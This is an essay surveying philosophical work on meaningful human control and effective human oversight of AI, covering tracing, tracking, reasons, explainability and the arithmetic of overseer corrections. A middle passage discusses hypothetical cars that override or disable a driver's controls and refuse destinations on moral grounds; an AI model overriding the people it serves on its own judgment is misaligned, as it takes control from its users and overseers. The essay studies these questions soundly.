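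Matthias was concerned with the culpability gap, which he attributed to machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before such machines, because so many people each contribute a little to what goes wrong. They also partly answer Matthias by arguing that a commander who knows a weapon is unpredictable and uses it anyway can be to blame when it kills civilians, even if nobody could have predicted those deaths. The commander needs to understand the weapon's limits, including its unpredictability, but not its inner workings. The same applies to a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on public roads. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci admit that the argument is more controversial for developers, who have less power over such decisions.

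Tracing directly addresses the culpability gap by requiring a person with both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. This requirement is meant to prevent accidents for which nobody is to blame, and to protect people from blame for accidents they had no fair chance to avoid. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, tracing also helps with the other three gaps, because people can explain their decisions or prevent harm only if they have the capacity and motivation to do so. A doctor needs to understand the AI system well enough to explain the decision to patients, and civil servants need a similar understanding to answer to citizens.

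However, the requirement of "at least one person" is too weak to close these other gaps by itself. Suppose an engineer at the software company fully understands a diagnostic system and accepts responsibility for it. This satisfies the tracing condition, but the doctor still cannot explain the diagnosis to the patient. To close the moral accountability gap, the person who has to give the explanation must understand the system. Similarly, public accountability requires the official to understand the system, even if a contractor already does.

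Some culpability gaps will remain. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some such gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. For healthcare AI that nobody can fully explain, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people who had an earlier chance to take precautions are answerable, meaning they have a duty to explain and justify their conduct, even if they were not at fault. Both proposals give the injured person someone to turn to, but neither makes a blameless person culpable.

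### Could the earlier self have known?

Tracing is easy in the case of drunk drivers because everyone knows that alcohol makes driving dangerous. Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that it is harder in many other cases. His best-known example is Jeff, a rude middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a despicable way. Vargas supposes that Jeff's character is now so fixed that he has no control over how he treats them. At 15, Jeff deliberately made himself more like the obnoxious boys who seemed to have success with girls. He controlled that decision, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen that it would lead him to mistreat employees decades later.

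Most people would say Jeff is responsible for how he treated the employees. But he had no control at the time, and when he did have control he could not foresee the outcome. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise our view of what a responsible person must know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the young Jeff could have known that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and that this is enough. He could not have known that he would lay off these employees on this day, or that he would ever lay off anyone, but Dan did not know which pedestrian he would hit either. Fischer and Tognazzini also doubt that Jeff lacks control, since we usually assume that even very rude people can restrain themselves.

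This reply matters for automated systems because designers can rarely foresee a particular accident. A car company that knows its sensors often miss pedestrians at night can be responsible for hitting one of them without having known who it would be. But if the outcome can be described too broadly, the reply makes every toolmaker responsible for harm involving their tools, since they can all foresee that someone, somewhere, will be hurt. The foreseeable outcome should at least be specific enough to show what precaution to take. A company that knows its car may miss pedestrians at night can improve the sensors or ban driving after dark, but it can't choose a precaution if it knows only that something may go wrong.

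Shabo thinks the reply may work for Jeff, but only because Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person. He describes Greg, who never made such a decision. As a schoolboy, Greg gradually copied his obnoxious classmates. He later seemed to grow out of it, but without knowing it he had lost the ability to care about people he considered beneath him. Years later, he recommends far more job cuts than his bosses expect, for the sake of a slightly larger bonus, and doesn't care at all about the people who will lose their jobs. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and argues that there was none at which Greg should have foreseen this. He tentatively suggests a compromise that keeps the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving but drops it for the slow formation of character.

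Other philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains responsibility in these cases, according to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016). On this view, Dan is responsible because getting drunk was reckless, and there is no need to trace the crash back to the party. Andrew Khoury goes further and, as Shabo reports, thinks that consequences are only evidence of how a person was disposed towards others when they acted. Dan would then be just as blameworthy if the road had been empty, and two commanders who knowingly deployed the same unpredictable weapon would be equally to blame even if only one of them killed anyone. The dispute makes little difference to what an organisation should do beforehand, because all sides would want it to look for people who take risks they ought to recognise.

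Greg's case is the more troubling one for overseers. Someone who checks an AI system's output may start out careful, find that it is almost always right, and check a little less each month, until after several years they no longer notice its mistakes. There may have been no point at which they should have foreseen that they would eventually harm a patient. Responsibility in Greg's case could be traced only to his own past, but an overseer also has an employer. If the employer knew, or should have known, that people in this job tend to stop checking, responsibility can be traced to the managers who did nothing about it.

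## Whose reasons must the system respond to, and which ones?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept that the commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over the weapon, because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. If control required good goals, anyone who knowingly committed a war crime with a weapon would have lacked control of it and could use that as an excuse.

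But the case exposes an ambiguity in the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, but they do not say whose. A system can be under control without always responding to its operator, as long as it responds well enough to other people, such as designers, legislators or policy-makers. It is also unclear whether a "reason" is what moves a person or what ought to move them. The commander's weapon responds to what the commander wants, but the weightiest moral reason in the situation is against attacking.

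### Proximal and distal reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) order reasons by how close they are to an act. Their main example is a car that can drive itself or let a person drive. Suppose it steers right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway because she is going home, where she wants an early night so that she can do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same turn. They call reasons close to a single act, such as the intention to steer right, proximal, and reasons further from it, such as plans, values and norms, distal.

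How distal a reason is depends mostly on time and complexity. A distal reason usually comes earlier than a proximal one and is made up of simpler ones, as a plan to drive home involves many turns and lane changes. Reasons are proximal or distal only relative to each other, so somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars is acting on a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. People can also have distal reasons without proximal ones. Train passengers, for example, plan to be home at a certain time but form no intentions about when the train should brake.

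| Reason | Distance from the act | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| To steer right now | Most proximal | The driver |
| To get home safely | More distal | The driver or a passenger |
| To help people after a crash | Most distal | Society, through its laws |

This ordering helps explain a failure that a test of the steering and brakes would miss. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in its "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. Tesla argued in its defence that he had not been watching the road, which drivers using this mode must do. The car responded to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination safely, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car failed to respond to this reason in two ways. It did not detect the lorry. It also had no means of detecting,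 earlier in the journey, that he was in no position to take over, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. Extra automation can increase control if it makes a car respond better to what people want overall.

Because people's reasons lie at different distances from the act, several people can control the same car at once, and so can a company or a state. Their reasons may conflict, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use a simple rule to illustrate how such conflicts could be resolved. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test, it responds to the most proximal.

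They imagine two drivers on the same foggy night. Lucy distrusts the automated mode and drives herself. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, so her car briefly takes over and steers around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Both reasons are her own, but the car acts on the plan because it is more distal. John is using the automated mode when he reaches the wreck. He knows that he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables his controls, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

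Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building cars like John's. They say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow, and that a different rule could give drivers more freedom.

A reason's distance from the act does not determine its importance. Suppose a driver swerves across a solid white line to avoid a fallen cyclist. The laws against crossing the line and against running people over are about equally far from the turn of the wheel, so the ordering does not show which should take priority. A government can also pass an unjust law, which would override the better judgement of everyone on the road if more distant reasons always took priority. The ordering helps identify who influences a system and at what level, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good.

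### What moves people and what ought to move them

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions, plans and goals are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations that people take themselves to be acting on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not anyone is moved by them. In his example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she is mistaken about the weather and has no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can also have the facts right but misjudge what those facts count in favour of.

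Both kinds of reason occur at every distance from the act, so ordering reasons from proximal to distal does not help to choose between the two kinds. Veluwenkamp found that other writers on meaningful human control used "reasons" for anything that motivates or explains behaviour. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also uses the word loosely, describing tracking in terms of a controller's intentions or reasons as if the two were interchangeable.

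A person's motivating reasons can conflict sharply with normative reasons. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a school that he believes is an arms store. A system that tracked his motivating reasons would help him destroy the building, while one that tracked normative reasons would respond to the presence of the children.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. Meaningful human control is plausible partly because it draws on theories that hold people responsible for what they do if they can respond to reasons. Those theories must explain why someone acting from addiction or under hypnosis is not responsible. People with an addiction do act on motivating reasons, since they want a high and believe the drug will provide it, but they cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. "Responding to reasons" must therefore mean responding to normative reasons in these theories,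 and an account of control that draws on these theories must mean the same.

Reason internalists would resist this sharp division because they think a person's normative reasons always depend on that person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many internalists mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be wrong for a machine to track people's actual motivations. Internalists who mean actual motivations have to accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to become better.

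The argument is convincing as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, whose agoraphobic person fails to act on a good reason. It does not reverse the verdict on the unlawful commander, even though the attack goes against the normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza require only a capacity to respond to such reasons. That is why Matilda has guidance control when she goes on waltzing despite the news about her mother. The commander could have recognised the reason against the attack and left the weapon in storage. As long as the commander counts as part of the system, the system had the capacity to respond, and the commander chose not to exercise it.

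A harder problem for Veluwenkamp is how far a machine should overrule people who have bad reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, agrees that a car might sensibly refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But he doubts that it should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, even if the passenger means to gamble away a child's college fund. One solution is to use the moral operational design domain of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues to exclude the choice of destination from what the car assesses. Veluwenkamp could also reply that an adult's decision to go somewhere is itself a normative reason to take them there. On either approach, what people actually want still matters, but only within limits that someone has to justify.

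### If a reason holds for everyone, whose is it?

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns responsibility and depends on a distinction between two kinds of normative reason. If a woman ought to visit someone because he is her father, a stranger does not share her reason. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. If she ought to visit him because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, her reason is agent-neutral, because anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. According to classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to do whatever produces the most happiness, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

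Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

He concludes that the original version of the account is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral. These include many versions of consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs.

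He supports the first premise by looking at why people wanted meaningful human control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death. To answer Sparrow, somebody must be responsible and we must be able to find out who. A weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties would have an admirable goal, but if it killed someone unjustly, that goal would not help us find who was responsible.

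Veluwenkamp supports the second premise by citing defenders of the account. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it and to what extent. Other researchers on automated driving have claimed that drivers are fully responsible for what a car does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions.

The third premise follows from what "agent-neutral" means. Let R(x) be the set of normative reasons that person x has about what the car should do. If all reasons are agent-neutral, then:

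R(operator) = R(designer)

These reasons are the same for the operator and the designer, so a car that responds to one person's reasons also responds to the other's, and its behaviour could not show that it was tracking the operator's reasons and not the designer's. Motivating reasons do not have this problem because they are mental states, which each belong to a particular person.

A utilitarian might reply that the shared aim of preventing deaths gives the operator and the designer different reasons because they are in different positions. The operator has a reason to brake, and the designer has a reason to improve the sensors. This is true, but their positions differ in what each of them can know and do. Tracing deals with those differences, so the reply does not show that tracking can identify who is responsible.

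Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward:

- Defenders of the account could deny that normative reasons are agent-neutral. This would commit them to one side of an old dispute in ethics and put off everyone on the other side.
- They could say that tracking concerns motivating reasons after all. They would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility from which the account started.
- They could give up the second premise. Tracking would describe how the system should behave, and tracing alone would settle who is responsible. Veluwenkamp finds this the most plausible option.

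Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lose little by giving up the second premise, because they already had a separate condition for finding a responsible person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio lose more, since they hoped that the ordering of reasons would help to show who is in control. But John's car illustrates why the premise is still worth giving up. If the car pulled over into a ditch, the fact that it was responding to a law about rescue would not make the legislators responsible for the accident. To find out who was, an investigator would have to ask who understood how the car pulls over and recognised their responsibility for it.

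### Can a role make a reason someone's own?

Kevin Baum and colleagues defend the link between tracking and responsibility in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that a person's role can turn a reason that might hold for everyone into that person's own. Their example is a research group leader who has an AI agent handle her correspondence on terms she sets in advance. She has a reason to make time for certain students because she supervises them, and a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because her institution requires it.

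Baum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Hardimon, who argued that some obligations come with a position in society. The reasons these obligations give the research leader are normative, because they apply whether or not she wants to act on them. They are also agent-relative, because they apply to her as the holder of the role. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone has, it enters the agent's instructions through her position. Baum and colleagues say that when the agent tracks confidentiality, it tracks her reason, and that this is why the responsibility is hers. They accept that their reply covers only cases in which someone holds a role and the system tracks the reasons that come with it.

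Within that limit, the reply works best for duties that only one person has. If nobody else supervises these students, there is little doubt whose reason the agent is following when it accepts their requests for meetings. The reply works less well for duties that several people share. An automated car's driver, its manufacturer and the road authority each have a role that includes a duty not to endanger pedestrians. A car that brakes for pedestrians is tracking a reason that belongs to all three, so its behaviour doesn't show which of them is responsible when it fails to brake. The pedestrians also have reasons the car should respond to, as patients do in a hospital, but they have no role in directing it.

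A utilitarian could question the reply even in the research leader's case, by arguing that she should see her students because more good comes of giving each student a particular supervisor. The underlying reason would still be agent-neutral, and her role would only determine whose job it is to act on it. We would know whom to ask if the agent turned away a student in trouble, but we would learn this from the list of who supervises whom, not from how the agent's behaviour changes with the reasons.

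The reply therefore explains well how roles help to assign responsibility, but it does less to show that tracking can assign it. In practice, this puts Baum and colleagues closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution than their disagreement suggests. Having a role is also not enough to make someone responsible. Someone whose role is to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on would fail the tracing condition if they had no idea what the button does.

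### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski argues that even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons often do not favour one course of action. He uses "reasons underdetermination" for cases in which the reasons for two options show neither that one is better nor that the two are equally good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist.

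Suppose that a piece of software advises this person by scoring each career out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| | Financial security | Enjoyment of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 | 4 |
| Clarinet | 3 | 9 |

To recommend one of them, the software has to combine the two scores. Let w be the weight it gives to security and 1 − w the weight it gives to enjoyment:

law = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

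clarinet = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

If w is 0.5, law wins by 6.5 to 6. If w is 0.4, the clarinet wins by 6.6 to 6. Nothing about the two careers makes one of these weights correct, because security and enjoyment are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement.

The totals are equal when w is 5/11, but this doesn't show that the careers are equally good or that the person should toss a coin. If the careers were equally good, a tiny rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice. Few people torn between law and music would find that such a rise settled the matter.

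Options can be comparable without a common unit. There is no unit of justice, as Kozlovski points out, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. Similarly, a job that scored 2 for security and 3 for enjoyment would rank below both law and the clarinet, however the two scores were weighted.

The software can therefore track the person's reasons up to a point. It would reject the bad job, but not if the job improved enough. But its choice between law and the clarinet depends on w, which may be a programmer's guess. With a different guess, the software would have given different advice to a person with the same reasons.

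Kozlovski argues that no existing proposal about tracking deals with this problem. Restricting a system to normative reasons doesn't help, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain reduces the number of reasons the system considers, but the remaining ones can still leave the choice open. He also objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would have to invent a unit of measurement to give each reason a "proximity value". This is partly unfair, since they say only the relative position of reasons matters. But even ranking reasons by proximity doesn't help with the two careers, because security and enjoyment are both distant, long-term goals.

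The problem also arises in military command. Kozlovski describes an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation. A decision-support system could assign a number to each factor and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd. Several responses are reasonable, and no amount of information or computing power would reveal a best one.

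He describes several possible remedies without choosing between them. Designers could arbitrarily adopt one precise version of the comparison, for example by fixing w at 0.5. Another approach comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when two options are "on a par", a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it. Designers could also have the system detect such cases and either pass them to a person or make no recommendation, although this would make it much less useful if such cases are common.

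These remedies differ in how much control they leave to people. A programmer who fixes w and tells nobody makes a choice that the reasons left open, on behalf of someone who may not know there was one. If that person sets w after seeing how much depends on it, the advice will change when their commitments change, as tracking requires. The tracking condition can therefore still be met when reasons underdetermine a choice, but designers have to arrange for the right person to make it.

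Underdetermination also makes tracing harder. Kozlovski discusses a case from an earlier paper by Baum and others, in which a manager, Herbert, rejects a job applicant, April, on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not. He is not to blame for the discrimination and cannot explain it to April, and her rejection does not express his values.

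A common proposal is to have such systems give reasons for their recommendations. This would help Herbert if it exposed the bias. But Kozlovski argues that a reason in favour of an option may not justify choosing it over another. He imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because bananas are creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the planner's explanation doesn't show why creaminess should count for more.

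The gap matters more if software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. A doctor who knows only that the first patient is younger cannot justify the decision to the second, who may have several facts in their favour. Kozlovski says the doctor would need to know the trade-offs built into the system. He also worries that when several options are reasonable, people will see no grounds for contesting whichever one the system recommends, and will gradually stop regarding the decisions as their own.

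The doctor does not have to prove that the first patient had the better claim, since nobody could in this case. But she is answerable for the decision, and she can explain it honestly if she knows that both claims were strong, how the hospital decided to rank such claims, and who decided this. The tracing condition should therefore also require somebody to understand where the system's designers made a choice that the reasons did not determine, as well as what the system can do.

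## What must the overseer understand and be able to do?

The doctor who has to defend a decision about an organ needs to know where the system's designers chose between reasonable options. Tracking and tracing don't determine what else she needs to know. They are conditions on the whole socio-technical system, so someone else in that system might have the understanding they require. An organisation appointing an overseer needs a more specific list of what that person must know and be able to do.

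### Four conditions on a person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They call an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has:

- causal power: they can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world, such as the system's output or its effects;
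- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation in which they are deciding;
- self-control: they can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: they want to do what the role is for, which here means reducing risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

An overseer can have any three of these and lack the fourth. Suppose a university uses software to rank applicants and asks an admissions officer to check the ranking.

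The first officer reads the files carefully and moves up an applicant whom the software ranked unfairly. But the university bases its offers on the software's original list, so she lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to make a difference.

The second officer's corrections do take effect, and she is alert and means well. But she lacks epistemic access because her screen shows only names and ranks, so she cannot tell which ranks are wrong.

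The third officer has the files and the power to change the ranking, but he lacks self-control because he is at the end of a double shift and keeps losing focus. The job itself may also cause this problem. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of automated vehicles, a task so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

The fourth officer is alert, well informed and able to change any rank. He lacks only fitting intentions, and he uses his position to move people of colour down the list.

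Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are what moral responsibility requires, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The fourth officer is responsible for what he does, which is why we can blame him. He resembles the commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Both have meaningful human control, but neither would be an effective overseer because they lack fitting intentions.

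An effective overseer also needs a real alternative, because oversight is useless if the overseer could not have changed anything. Sterz and colleagues equate self-control with guidance control, but guidance control does not require a real alternative. Fischer's driver with the faulty steering has guidance control even though he could not have turned any other way.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because overseers of different systems need different degrees of power and knowledge. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power or knowledge is enough in a given case.

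Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to secure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with bad intentions or conflicting interests, though a motivating job could make suitable intentions more likely. The employer may create the conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview but also correct the software's unfairness, which requires inviting people who look weaker on paper. The employer could remove this conflict by giving the two tasks to different people.

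### Four properties of a system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues approach the same problem from the designer's side. They propose four properties for any system in which people and AI work together. The first is a moral operational design domain, which limits the situations in which the system ought to work.

The second property is that the people and the software have compatible representations of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control, neither is steering. This property covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but it also applies to the software, which must allow for human limits such as the time a driver needs to take over.

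The third property is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from earlier work on human-machine systems by Flemisch and others:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A company breaks this rule if it holds a manager responsible for hiring decisions that he merely signs. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to prevent organisations from using such people as scapegoats.

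The fourth property is an explicit link between what the AI does and the people whose decisions led to it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and anyone who later investigates a bad outcome should be able to find the decisions behind it. This requires keeping records, which neither Sterz and colleagues' conditions nor the original tracing condition includes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be a stricter form of tracing.

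None of the four properties concerns what the overseer wants. A system with all four could still have the racist admissions officer as its overseer, although the records would make his changes easier to find.

### Does the overseer need to know how the system works?

An overseer might need to know how the system reaches its outputs, or might only need to know when those outputs are reliable. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend the first view in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They introduced the case of Herbert, a manager who follows an accredited hiring system and unknowingly discriminates against April.

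The argument relies on the fact that one act can fit several descriptions. Someone who flips a light switch and, in a way nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. If the system showed him that it had relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might realise that the university is a historically Black one and check how the system had rated similar applicants.

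Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert disagrees with the system. He reads the ten highest-ranked applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her experience, grades, foreign language and work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case his reasons for hiring her would count against it. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. It would be arbitrary even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, because he cannot direct his decision towards any goal.

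*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues that operators who approve outputs without knowing the reasons for them act as instruments of the system. The only reason they could give for a decision is that the AI recommended it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt defenders' claim that explanations can give users a reason to trust a black box, an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. Engineers typically explain one by building a second program that shows which variables led to an output. But the second program may itself ignore important variables or group cases misleadingly, so users need a reason to trust it too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the explanation only moves the problem to the second program.

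They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy outputs most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the dose. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the algorithm:

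- tests against known solutions and experimental data;
- checks on whether a result depends on some quirk of the model;
- the record of past successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that doctors can be responsible for what they do with a black box. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though many could not fully explain how the scanners work.

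A high score is not enough to show that a system is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It sorted about 95% of them correctly. Durán argues that a person's face can't justify believing that they are a criminal, and that developers can manufacture a high score by choosing the data and settings. He therefore also requires sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers.

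Durán uses this case to argue against explanation, since describing the facial features that the network used would only repeat how it got its answer. But he concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation could use such a description to show that the network had used nothing of scientific importance. An explanation could similarly show that the husky classifier relied on the snow. Explanations are therefore useful as evidence about reliability, and Durán and Jongsma themselves add transparency to their list of indicators.

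Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a reliable system can become unreliable. They imagine a system that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may start to overestimate how severe these patients' disease is. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation and stays well looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem.

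They also worry about values hidden in a recommendation. A patient whose doctor follows a black box cannot find out whether its advice to have chemotherapy depends on the assumption that a longer life is worth the pain. Durán and Jongsma partly agree, because they hold that a system's reliability justifies believing its output but does not by itself justify acting on it. If a reliable system identifies a premature baby as at risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe, but they cannot tell from the prediction alone which choice is better.

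Figures about reliability can sometimes resolve a disagreement like Herbert's without any explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is right about whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist 90% of the time, that Herbert is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Then:

system right, Herbert wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases

Herbert right, system wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases

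Herbert and the system disagree in 34% of cases, and the system is right in about 79% of these (27/34). If Herbert knows nothing else that bears on the disagreement, he should follow the system, and his decision will not be arbitrary.

But by the same calculation, he should follow the system every time they disagree. He would then never correct an error, and the company would not need him. To be useful, Herbert needs a way to tell when the system is probably wrong. He might get this from an explanation of its output, a fact about April that the system did not have, or the knowledge that it often misjudges people with foreign degrees. Of these, only the explanation tells him anything about how the system reached its output.

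Durán and Jongsma are right, then, that an overseer can correct errors without knowing how the system works. But the overseer has to know in which kinds of case the system is reliable. An overall success rate does not show this, and somebody has to keep the knowledge up to date. Explanation becomes necessary when nothing else would distinguish good outputs from bad, or when the overseer owes somebody an account of the decision. Durán and Jongsma think a doctor owes patients an explanation of the treatments, not of the algorithm. That may be enough for a patient who can choose between treatments, but April has no such choice, and she could fairly object if Herbert told her only that the system is usually right.

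### Having the power to overrule and being able to use it

A line in a job description can give an overseer the authority to overrule a system, but the overseer can use that authority only if the conditions of the job allow it.

Time limits how many errors even a skilled overseer can find. Suppose she has to approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 outputs, or 24% of them. If 40 of the 400 are wrong and she chooses at random which to check, she will see, on average, fewer than ten of the errors.

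Sterz and colleagues mention tools that select which outputs a person should review. They also describe systems that decide alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise give a person a short list to choose from. Either could work better than checking at random, but the overseer will never find an error that the selection misses. The designers therefore need to understand that they are deciding which errors she can correct.

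Workplace rules can discourage overseers from using the authority they formally have. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may let a doubtful output through if they expect trouble justifying their decision. But having to explain decisions can also make people more attentive, so abolishing the reports may not help. An employer could instead ask for reasons for some approvals as well, so that agreeing with the system is not always easier.

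An overseer also needs a reasonable alternative to accepting the output. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line. Someone who can only halt the line has causal power, but will probably tolerate many small faults before using it. A way to slow the machine or take over manually would make that power more useful.

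Finally, the overseer needs skill, which may fade because of the automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a driver who has final authority over an automated car may lose track of what is happening on the road and, after enough journeys without driving, become worse at it. They conclude that people with final authority cannot act on their responsibility unless they also have the ability. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later, although studies have found inconsistent benefits from such measures.

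A merely formal power may also affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash than participants with a choice. Their feelings were reasonable if they could not have prevented the crash. But the tracing condition requires somebody to recognise their own responsibility, and overseers are less likely to do so if their organisation gives them no real choice.

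### When overruling adds errors

An overseer who has the time and authority to overrule a system can still make its results worse. In a hypothetical example, a system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and two overseers, Ana and Ben, each correct 40 of these errors. Ana also wrongly overrules 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 errors and brings the total to 105. Ben wrongly overrules 2% of them, which adds 18 errors and brings the total to 78.

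| | No overseer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors that remain | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Total errors | 100 | 105 | 78 |

Ana corrects 40% of the system's errors, but she introduces five more errors than she corrects by changing outputs that were right. Ben catches no more errors than Ana and does better only because he leaves more of the correct outputs unchanged.

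More generally, let E be the number of errors the system makes in N cases, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrules:

total errors = E(1 − c) + (N − E)w

The overseer reduces the total only if w is less than cE/(N − E), which here is 40/900, or about 4.4%. That means the overseer has to be right more than half the times they overrule the system. Ana is right in 40 of 85 such cases (47%) and Ben in 40 of 58 (69%).

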